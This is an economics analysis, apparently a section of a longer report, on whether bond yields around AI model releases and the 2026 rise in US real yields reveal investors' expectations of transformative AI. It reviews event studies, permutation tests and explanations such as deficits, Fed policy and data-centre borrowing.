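The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main model. The dates run from November 30, 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to December 11, 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose these companies because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

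Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and again from 30 days before to 30 days after. These windows overlap heavily because 16 of the release dates fall in 2025. The average trading day that year belongs to nearly four of the longer windows. They used a regression to divide each day's change in yields among the releases around it, assuming that every release has the same effect.

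Around AI model releases, Treasury yields fell on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and they were still lower about six weeks after the release. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the drop. In the simple theory, the thirty-year yield would fall by 0.1 percentage points if investors lowered their estimate of the chance of transformative AI within thirty years from 10% to about 7%.

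### How unusual the falls were

Yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to check how often random dates would show equally large changes. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates in each year as the actual releases. The test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is random, which would be wrong if one company's release prompted a rival to release its own model sooner.

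Their time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real pattern of release dates and pairing it with yields from up to 199 trading days earlier or later. It leaves out the eight releases after July 7, 2025, because it needs so much later data.

The table shows the p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Andrews and Farboodi tested twelve yields, so they corrected the p-values for the chance that one would look unusual by luck.

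| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 (22 in the time-shift test) | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| AI forecast moved earlier (17) | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| AI forecast moved earlier | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| AI forecast moved later (13) | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| AI forecast moved later | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
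| All 30, by size of forecast change | Rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 |

For all releases together, only one of the four results is significant, and it depends on the choice of window. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the p-values for the two windows can be combined by doubling the smaller one, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence that yields fall around releases in general is therefore only suggestive.

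The evidence is stronger for releases that seemed to bring good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi identified these with a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear. Such a system must pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. For the releases where it moved earlier, twice the smaller p-value is 0.014 in the permutation test and 0.06 in the time-shift test. Where it moved later, yields did not move unusually in either direction.

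A significant fall in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. The rank correlation is a better test because it measures whether bigger shifts toward an earlier forecast came with bigger falls in yields. In the shorter window they clearly did, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. In the longer window the correlation is only 0.22, and the corrected p-value for all the yields together is 0.441. A longer window includes more unrelated news, which would weaken a real relationship, but a coincidental one would also tend to weaken.

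### The price-ratio test

If investors became less worried about extinction, or less hopeful about unlimited abundance, bonds would be worth more to them and yields would fall. To check whether this alone could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi compared an ordinary Treasury bond with a TIPS that matures on the same date.

Suppose the Treasury bond would be worth $40 today and the TIPS $60 if there were no chance of an extreme outcome. If AI has a 10% chance of making both payments worthless, the prices are $36 and $54. If that chance drops to 5%, they rise to $38 and $57. Both yields fall, but the Treasury bond still costs two-thirds as much as the TIPS. A change in the probability of an extreme outcome cannot change this ratio.

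For bonds that pay out in h years, the ratio depends on the two yields:

Treasury price / TIPS price = ((1 + Treasury yield) / (1 + TIPS yield))^(−h)

Around AI releases, the ratio rose for bonds with maturities of nine years or more. The rise was marginally significant at nine years and more significant at longer maturities. Changing beliefs about extinction or unlimited abundance therefore can't be the only reason yields fell, though they may be part of the reason.

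The test doesn't identify the other part. Treasury bonds gained value relative to TIPS, which suggests investors expected less inflation in the long run or worried less about it. A small change in how easily investors could sell TIPS would also affect the result. At a twenty-year maturity, narrowing the gap between the two yields by 0.05 percentage points raises the ratio by about 1%.

### From yields to beliefs

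Andrews and Farboodi used real forward rates for years 10 to 20, calculated from TIPS, to estimate how much beliefs changed. In their simple model, news about uncertainty would have changed the slope of these rates, but the slope barely changed. The level of the rates, which reflects growth and extreme outcomes, fell by 0.098 percentage points per release relative to other dates, a larger fall than in about 99% of the random sets.

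If the whole fall in yields came from a lower probability of extreme outcomes, the average release reduced that yearly probability by 0.098 percentage points. If it all came from lower expected growth, the average release reduced expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points. The second figure is half the first because σ is 0.5 in the model, so each percentage point of growth moves the real rate by two points.

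Across 30 releases, these changes add up to 2.93 percentage points of yearly probability or 1.47 percentage points of yearly growth. These totals are hard to believe because the thirty-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. If a yearly risk of 2.9% had accounted for part of that yield, investors would have accepted a yield of about −1.3% without the risk. Andrews and Farboodi also find the magnitudes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and discuss alternative explanations such as inequality and safer public finances.

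The estimated effect per release has also shrunk since the paper's September 2025 version, which used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and a different method. That version estimated that the average release reduced the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.208 percentage points, about twice the later figure.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, used three-day windows around 26 releases and removed estimated risk premiums from yields. They found that investors' expectations of the long-run real short-term rate fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total, or roughly 0.01 points per release, about a tenth of Andrews and Farboodi's 0.098. The difference comes partly from the shorter windows and partly from removing the premiums. The bond manager PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, likewise attributes about half of the fall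 in long yields around releases to the term premium.

### Problems with the dates

Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports day-by-day changes for a similar set of releases. Around 24 releases of proprietary models, the ten-year yield fell by 0.195 percentage points relative to its trend, with 0.125 points of that coming before the release day. Over the three days around the release, it fell by only 0.059 points, close to the 0.066 points that Kung, Lustig and Paron report for 17 releases.

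Leaks could explain some of the early movement. The evaluator METR received OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. But bond investors would have had to learn about a model two or three weeks early and judge its importance correctly. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds for the week in which OpenAI released GPT-5 began to rise only four days beforehand, although information about the model had been emerging for months. Other news may instead have caused the early falls, or companies may choose to release models when markets are doing well.

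With so few events, other news can easily distort the result. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model both appeared on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis with different sets of one, two or three dates removed. Yields still fell around the good-news releases in every case, though removing some combinations made the fall statistically insignificant.

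They also controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. Separately, they drew their random dates only from days with other scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, Treasury auctions and technology conferences. The falls in yields around good-news releases remained significant at long maturities in both checks. These checks are useful, but they can't account for everything else that happens in six or twelve weeks.

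Christensen and Rudebusch reduce this problem by using three-day windows, and they still find that the ten-year TIPS yield fell by about one percentage point in total over the 75 trading days in those windows. However, falling yields around prominent dates were not unique to AI, since the same yield fell by about 1.2 points in three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings between 2020 and September 2025.

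The 2025 releases are a fairer test than the earlier ones because they were outside the main sample in which Andrews and Farboodi first found the pattern. Yields again fell around good-news releases that year, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only nine such dates. After disappointing releases, yields rose in some years and fell in others.

TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around good-news releases, which fits poorly with expectations of a distant boom. The larger fall at short maturities could reflect news about monetary policy or the near future, but expected rate cuts alone would not explain why forward rates for years 10 to 20 also fell.

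Share prices offer little support either, since neither the S&P 500 nor shares in Nvidia, which makes chips for many AI companies, moved consistently around the releases. One might expect a model that changed expectations for the whole economy to move Nvidia's shares, but their price varies so much from day to day that 30 releases might not be enough to detect a moderate effect.

### Why yields don't rise after disappointments

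Yields fell after good news about AI but, on average, did not rise after bad news. Yet if good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them. If investors' expectations are right on average, good and bad surprises should cancel out over many releases, leaving little average change in yields.

Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the seemingly disappointing releases were not bad news overall, because a release can delay the expected date of one kind of AI while making powerful AI seem more certain. On another Metaculus question they examined, the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the other 13.

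This evidence comes almost entirely from 2022 and 2023. By autumn 2023 the forecast was consistently above 95%, so later releases could hardly raise it. The explanation also requires AI progress to have repeatedly surprised investors in the same direction for three years. This is possible, since forecasters made a similar mistake about productivity in the 1990s.

### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in the original study were closed, meaning the company does not release the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Björkegren added open releases from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models released between November 2022 and August 2025.

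The table shows the estimated change in yields, in percentage points, by about three weeks after a release. The ranges cover the last several days of the window.

| Thirty-year yield | After closed releases | After open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bonds | −0.13 to −0.18 | +0.11 to +0.15 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| TIPS | −0.07 to −0.10 | +0.07 to +0.09 | 0.15 to 0.18 |

The difference between open and closed releases is statistically significant for both kinds of bond. The fall in Treasury yields after closed releases is also significant, but the rise after open ones is less certain, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08. When Björkegren used medians instead of averages, most of that rise was within the range that random dates produced. Across all 47 models, the effect on yields was close to zero.

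Open models could raise yields by encouraging more companies to invest. A firm that can adapt a model itself may want to borrow for computers and staff, whereas one that rents a closed model pays a fee. Open models might also spread the gains from AI more widely, or raise fears of misuse. Björkegren doesn't claim to know which explanation is right.

Open and closed models are often released close together, so it is hard to see how bond yields could respond so differently to the two kinds. OpenAI released o1, a closed model, on December 5, 2024, and Meta released Llama 3.3, an open one, the next day. The windows around these two releases share 30 of their 31 trading days. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open model and the closed GPT-5 within two days of each other. The regression can separate the two effects only by using other releases and assuming that all releases of the same kind have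 the same effect.

Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in how yields moved around releases that brought the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that pushed it later. But when Andrews and Farboodi added the open models of Meta and DeepSeek, they still found that yields fell mainly around good-news releases, though the result became less significant. The two samples contain different models and end at different dates, but if investors were responding strongly to the pace of AI progress, the pattern should not depend so much on which models a researcher includes.

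### A reaction in the opposite direction

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. If the falls in yields are real, at least some bond investors think AI matters for the wider economy. But yields can fall on AI news without anyone expecting AI to transform the economy. An extra 0.014 percentage points of yearly growth would improve public finances enough to lower Treasury yields by 0.1 percentage points, on Kung, Lustig and Paron's figures.

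The direction of the yield changes is a bigger problem for the early-warning claim. An observer who relied on the Ramsey rule would have concluded from the falling yields that investors expected slower growth or less danger from AI. Over the same weeks, Metaculus forecasters moved their dates for general AI earlier. Unless the observer knew which mechanism was moving yields, they could not have told from a rise or a fall whether investors expected AI sooner.

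Much larger changes in expectations may not move yields in the same direction, since safer public finances, for example, can lower Treasury yields only so far. Small falls in yields around new models are therefore compatible with a sharp rise if investors ever become confident of explosive growth.

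## The rise in real yields in 2026

Yields tended to fall around AI model releases through 2025, but in 2026 the ten-year US real yield rose by about one percentage point. The Ramsey rule predicts a rise if investors become more confident that AI will make them richer, and some bond strategists gave this explanation. Others blamed government deficits, the Federal Reserve, or the bonds that AI companies were selling to pay for data centres.

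### Yields and share prices in early December

Ten-year TIPS yielded 1.72% on February 27, according to Convextrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). Their average monthly yield rose from 2.04% in May to 2.64% in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives the yield on December 2 as 2.91%. Thirty-year real yields were close to 3% by August. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that this was the highest yield at which the Treasury had sold such bonds since October 2001.

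The table combines the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026) with figures from EconoTimes. The two-year and ten-year yields for 2025 are the 2026 yields minus the yearly changes reported by EconoTimes. The thirty-year real yield for December 2025 is the monthly average from the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The thirty-year nominal yield is the year-end figure implied by Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

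| | December 2025 | November 19, 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year real yield | 1.85% | 2.88% | 2.91% |
| Thirty-year real yield | 2.58% | 3.24% | – |
| Two-year nominal yield | 3.52% | 4.76% | 4.86% |
| Ten-year nominal yield | 4.11% | 5.04% | 5.07% |
| Thirty-year nominal yield | 4.83% | 5.40% | – |
| Ten-year breakeven inflation | 2.26% | 2.16% | 2.16% |
| Ten-year minus two-year yield | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

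Breakeven inflation, the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds, fell slightly over the year, so higher real yields accounted for the whole rise in nominal ten-year yields. This is surprising, because a war with Iran had made oil much more expensive. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, quotes Deutsche Bank analysts who put the rise in the oil price at about 73% and expected consumer price inflation to reach 3.6% in September, up from 2.4% in January. Investors apparently thought the extra inflation would be temporary.

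The term spread narrowed, whereas the prospect of a distant boom would have widened it. Real rates also rose less at longer horizons. The real forward rate for years 10 to 30 rose half a percentage point, from about 2.9% in December 2025 to 3.4% in November 2026 (ignoring coupon payments), while the real rate for the first ten years rose a full point. In late 1999 the same forward rate was about 4%. Investors who thought a boom might start within a few years could have produced this pattern, but so could investors who expected the Fed to keep raising rates.

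Nominal yields peaked in early October. The ten-year yield reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002, and the thirty-year yield 5.69%, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

Share prices held up for most of the year. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stood at 7,725 on August 19 (Richmond 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Level Since 2007*) and was still within 1% of its record in late September. By November 30 it had slipped to 7,345 (Tiarsmith 2026, *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*). Analysts expected third-quarter profits to be 29% higher than a year earlier, so shares probably became cheaper relative to profits that autumn. Higher real yields or doubts about AI could explain this.

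Chipmakers' shares had fallen by more than 20% by late August. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports that their price-to-sales ratios were 40 to 50% lower when based on the sales analysts expected in two years than when based on the past year's sales. The usual gap is 20%. Because both ratios use the same share price, the gap shows only that analysts expected sales to grow by 67 to 100% in two years instead of the usual 25%. It can't show by itself that investors were already preparing for a peak in earnings, as Jacob Manoukian, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, thought.

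### Government deficits and Treasury buybacks

Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that the American government was on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion in 2026, or 6% of GDP. France's deficit was about 5% of GDP and Britain's about 4%. Real yields rose in Europe too, where one fund manager told Robertson that defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more than AI. The European rise fits the view that governments were competing for savings. But savers can move money across borders, so an expected American AI boom should also have raised yields in Europe.

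Large deficits explain the high level of yields better than their rise in 2026, because the American deficit had been about as large the year before. For deficits to explain the rise, investors would have had to become more pessimistic about future deficits. Plante and colleagues estimate that each percentage point increase in the ratio of debt to GDP adds 0.03 points to long-term rates. At that rate, yields would rise by one point only if investors expected the ratio to be about 33 points higher than they had previously thought.

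Estimates of the long-run real short-term rate rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch found that fiscal news accounted for about 20% of this rise, and they think that figure is probably too high because they were generous in choosing which events to count. News about AI and monetary policy didn't account for any of it, so they call the rise a puzzle. Their data end before the 2026 rise, but their results are a reason to be cautious about explaining it.

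Investors might also want a higher term premium because they distrust the government's finances. Fraser Jenkins (2026), in *An Invidious Choice?*, considers this at least as likely an explanation as expected growth. But if investors feared that the government would inflate its debt away, breakeven inflation should have risen. Distrust should also have weakened the dollar, which fell sharply in August but was rising again in early December. A fear of default, or a glut of long bonds, could still have raised real yields without raising expected inflation.

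The dollar's fall in August followed an announcement that the Treasury would buy back more of its long-term debt than investors expected. Brooks (2026) describes the buybacks in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* as an attempt to cap yields artificially. When the Treasury buys long bonds and issues shorter ones to pay for them, investors have fewer long bonds and may accept a lower yield on them. Thirty-year yields dropped by about 0.09 points that week, then partly recovered. An effect of this size is small compared with the year's rise, but it makes the thirty-year yield a slightly worse guide to investors' beliefs, as similar purchases did in 2000.

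### Monetary tightening and the end of bond buying

The Fed's policy rate averaged 3.88% in both November 2025 and November 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Reference Tables Interest Rates* (2026). The Fed had cut the rate in between and started raising it again in September. The change over the year was therefore in the rate's expected path. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reports that investors were almost certain of another quarter-point rise on December 9. The two-year yield was about a percentage point above the policy rate.

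These expectations explain only part of the rise in ten-year yields. The two-year yield rose by 1.34 points over the year. Spread over ten years, that accounts for 0.27 points of the 0.96-point rise in the ten-year yield. The other 0.69 points came from higher forward rates for years 3 to 10. If investors expected the Fed to keep rates high for that long, they must have thought the economy could bear it, possibly because it would grow faster.

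Fraser Jenkins argued in September that expected rate rises were a poor explanation because the yield curve was as steep as it had been in years. That objection was much weaker by December, when the ten-year yield was only 0.21 percentage points above the two-year yield.

Central banks had also stopped buying government bonds. ABN AMRO's *Rising bond yields* explains that investors who care more about price and risk now hold a larger share of the market, which raises the term premium. But the Fed stopped adding to its holdings in 2022, so this better explains why yields have been higher since the pandemic than why they began to rise in February 2026.

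### Borrowing for data centres and expecting to be rich

AI can raise real interest rates in two ways that commentators often confuse. Firms need capital to take advantage of AI, and households may save less because they expect higher earnings. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor whom Christensen and Rudebusch quote, distinguished between the two in a 2026 speech. He had modestly raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity.

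In the first case, a company borrows $10 billion to build data centres. The construction needs workers, steel and electrical equipment that would otherwise have been used to build houses or factories, and interest rates rise until someone else postpones a project. This can happen even if most investors think AI will be no more than a useful product. The pressure on rates should ease once the company stops building.

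In the second case, people save less because they expect to be richer, and the early-warning claim is based on this effect. The two cases are connected, since companies build data centres because they expect AI to be valuable. But heavy borrowing is mainly evidence of what the borrowers and their lenders expect.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and other AI companies sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to Robertson. At that pace they would sell about $350 billion in a year, or roughly 1% of American GDP. If corporate debt raises yields as much as Plante and colleagues estimate government debt does, these bonds would add only about 0.03 percentage points to yields.

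That calculation leaves out what the companies spend from their own profits. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest about $755 billion in 2026. The increase is about 1.2% of GDP. If it affected rates like a lasting increase in the government deficit, Laubach's estimate would imply a rise of about 0.3 percentage points. Both figures are rough, because AI firms can raise money worldwide and much of what they buy is imported. They suggest data centres could explain part of the rise in real yields, but probably not most of it.

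The evidence for the second effect is more indirect. Phillips describes a common rule of thumb among analysts that if most of a rise in yields is real, investors must expect stronger growth. In the month to September 25, the five-year nominal yield rose 0.72 percentage points, of which 0.66 came from the real yield. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that the rise in ten-year yields since February was also mostly real. But deficits, data centres and expected rate rises also increase real yields, so analysts can't use this rule to separate their effects from that of expected growth.

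The News International reports that strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long yields to AI, and most of the rest to inflation and deficits. They attributed about 70% of AI's share to expectations of higher productivity and 25% to corporate borrowing. If yields rose by one percentage point in total, expected productivity would account for about 0.14 points and borrowing for 0.05. Any such estimate depends on a guess at what yields would have been without AI.

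If real yields rise by 0.5 to 2 points for each extra point of expected growth, as the 1990s suggest, a contribution of 0.14 points would mean that investors had raised their growth forecasts by only 0.07 to 0.28 points a year. The German development bank KfW (2026) cites slightly higher estimates from the Dallas Fed and Goldman Sachs, which expect AI to add about 0.3 points to annual growth. That would raise yields by 0.15 to 0.6 points. Even if higher expected growth caused the entire one-point rise in ten-year real yields, investors would have raised their growth forecasts by only 0.5 to 2 points a year, which is closer to the computer boom than to transformative AI.

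### Brooks's case against AI

Brooks, an economist who blames government deficits for the rise in yields, based his argument on the national accounts. In any country, the net saving of households, companies and the government adds up to the current account balance. During the technology boom around 2000, nonfinancial American companies went from net savers to net borrowers, and for a few years their borrowing matched the entire current account deficit. In the first quarter of 2026, these companies were still net savers, while the government was borrowing heavily. Brooks concluded that AI investment was not the reason for higher yields.

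The comparison is evidence against the idea that AI companies had used up the country's savings, but the data end in early 2026, before most of the rise in real yields. Companies can also push rates up while remaining net savers. Suppose they have $100 billion left after paying dividends, invest $60 billion and lend the other $40 billion. If AI leads them to invest $90 billion, they are still net savers, but they lend only $10 billion, so other borrowers have $30 billion less to compete for.

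The comparison also can't test whether investors expect to be richer. If they do and therefore try to save less, rates can rise while total saving stays the same, because higher rates lead people to keep saving as much as before. The size of the government's deficit isn't evidence that the deficit caused yields to change, either.

AI shares fell after the November midterm elections because investors worried about tighter rules and permits for data centres. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) treated this as a natural experiment, reasoning that if AI had been raising long-term yields, they should now fall. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but the forward rate for years 10 to 20 did not. Brooks took this as evidence that investors wanted compensation for fiscal risk.

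Brooks also used the monthly jobs report for a smaller test of whether investors thought growth depended on AI. If they did, Brooks argued, good news about jobs should have moved yields less than usual in a week when AI shares were falling. Employers had added 165,000 jobs, compared with a forecast of 70,000, and the two-year yield rose by 0.05 percentage points, which Brooks considered too much to fit that view. But the two-year yield mainly reflects what investors expect the Fed to do next, so this test is weak evidence about growth in the 2030s.

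Three weeks earlier, long yields had reacted to an AI scare as Brooks thought they should. On October 15 the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points and the thirty-year yield by 0.10, while the two-year yield barely moved, which implies that the forward rate for years 10 to 30 fell by about 0.1 points. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, points out that two reports that day showed higher inflation than expected, which would normally raise yields. That week, bonds issued by the data-centre company CoreWeave had fallen below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner estimated that data-centre operators needed $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 but would get only $3.6 trillion. Yardeni concludes that investors were lowering their growth forecasts, and that stronger growth had caused much of the earlier rise in yields.

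The two episodes point in opposite directions, and each has other explanations. An election can change what investors expect about taxes and spending, so higher expected deficits might have cancelled the effect of AI on long forward rates in November. In October, investors may have moved money from risky shares and corporate bonds into government bonds. They did so on November 16, when technology shares fell again, according to Morningstar's *Treasury Yields Fall, German Bunds' Tick Higher* (2026). Yields rose on December 1 after shares had recovered, as one would expect if investors no longer needed a safe place for their money.

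Bad news for AI companies isn't necessarily bad news about AI, because competition could make AI cheap, bankrupting data-centre operators while their customers become much richer. Railway passengers similarly gained from lines that ruined shareholders. Andrews and Farboodi also found that yields fell around releases that brought good news about AI progress. If yields fall after both good and bad news, changes in expected growth can't explain every fall.

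### Growth expectations in AI companies' budgets

AI companies' investment is a more direct measure of what their managers expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) begins with the rise in spending by five large technology firms, from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

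In the model, the AI sector occasionally has a productivity boom. Firms keep investing until another data centre would add nothing to their profits, so the size of their investment shows how large a boom they expect. One boom has to multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7 to match spending from 2024 to 2027. Further booms in 2028 and 2029 each have a 50% chance of occurring. Depending on whether they do, output in 2030 is 5 to 58 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be, and AI makes up 8 to 39% of the economy.

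The model predicts that average growth of 7% would raise the safe rate by half a percentage point. Ten-year real yields rose about twice that much in 2026, so on this model, bond investors could have shared the technology companies' optimism without pushing yields any higher.

The weakest step is treating investment as a forecast. Managers may build data centres because they fear losing customers to a rival, even if they expect the industry to earn poor returns. Windfall Trust notes that the results also depend on assumptions about market power, because a firm with little competition can expect high profits from a smaller improvement in technology. The 50% probabilities come from the range of industry forecasts, so investment alone doesn't imply 7% growth.

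### What probability could the yields reflect?

The limit that follows from the Ramsey rule implies that AI alone could raise the thirty-year yield by one percentage point only if investors saw at least a 26% chance of transformative AI within thirty years. The chance would have to be higher if AI made the bond's payment less valuable but not worthless. For example, if a boom halved the payment's value, the chance would have to be about 52%.

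The thirty-year real yield rose by 0.66 percentage points between December 2025 and November 19, 2026. If AI caused all of the rise, and investors had previously given transformative AI no chance, the rise implies that they now give it at least an 18% chance of arriving within thirty years. On the same assumptions, the 1.06-point rise in the ten-year yield implies at least a 10% chance within ten years. If AI caused only a fifth of each rise, as ING estimates, these minimums fall to about 4% and 2%.

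We can estimate how high the probability could be by using the whole yield instead of the recent rise. If the ten-year real yield would have been zero without AI, as it often was in the 2010s, then the full 2.91 points reflect AI. That corresponds to a 25% chance that the bond will be worthless to its holder within ten years. The same assumption gives 62% for the thirty-year bond. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years could add as much as 6.9 points to the ten-year yield. Investors could believe the chance is that high at a yield of 2.91% only if the yield would otherwise have been about −4%, or if one of the mechanisms that lower safe rates were very strong.

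Some AI forecasters think the chance is that high or higher. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, so comparing it with bond yields requires an assumption about how much growth would follow.

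The table shows how many percentage points such beliefs would add to the ten-year yield if faster growth began two years from now and lasted for the rest of the decade. It assumes log utility, impatience of 1% and growth of 2% without AI. It also assumes that bondholders share fully in the growth and that nobody fears a disaster they would survive. The last row gives the limit, which applies if AI makes the bond worthless within ten years.

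| Growth after AI arrives | 35% chance | 50% chance | 65% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| Bond becomes worthless | 4.3 | 6.9 | 10.5 |

Real yields rose by about one percentage point in 2026. They would have risen far more if investors had accepted the AI Futures Project's dates and expected 30% growth soon afterwards. The rise is about the right size if investors accepted the dates but expected growth of only 5%. They might have thought regulation, construction and a shortage of electricity would slow the economic effects of even superhuman AI. Bond yields are therefore much stronger evidence against imminent explosive growth than against imminent superhuman AI.

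The table is also based on the assumption that all investors agree. Suppose instead that people with a tenth of all wealth believe there is a 50% chance of 30% growth starting in two years, and everyone else believes there is no chance. The ten-year yield would rise by only about half a percentage point, because bond prices roughly reflect the average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Nearly half of the rise in 2026 could therefore in principle have come from a small group with very strong beliefs about AI, and the rest from deficits and the Fed.
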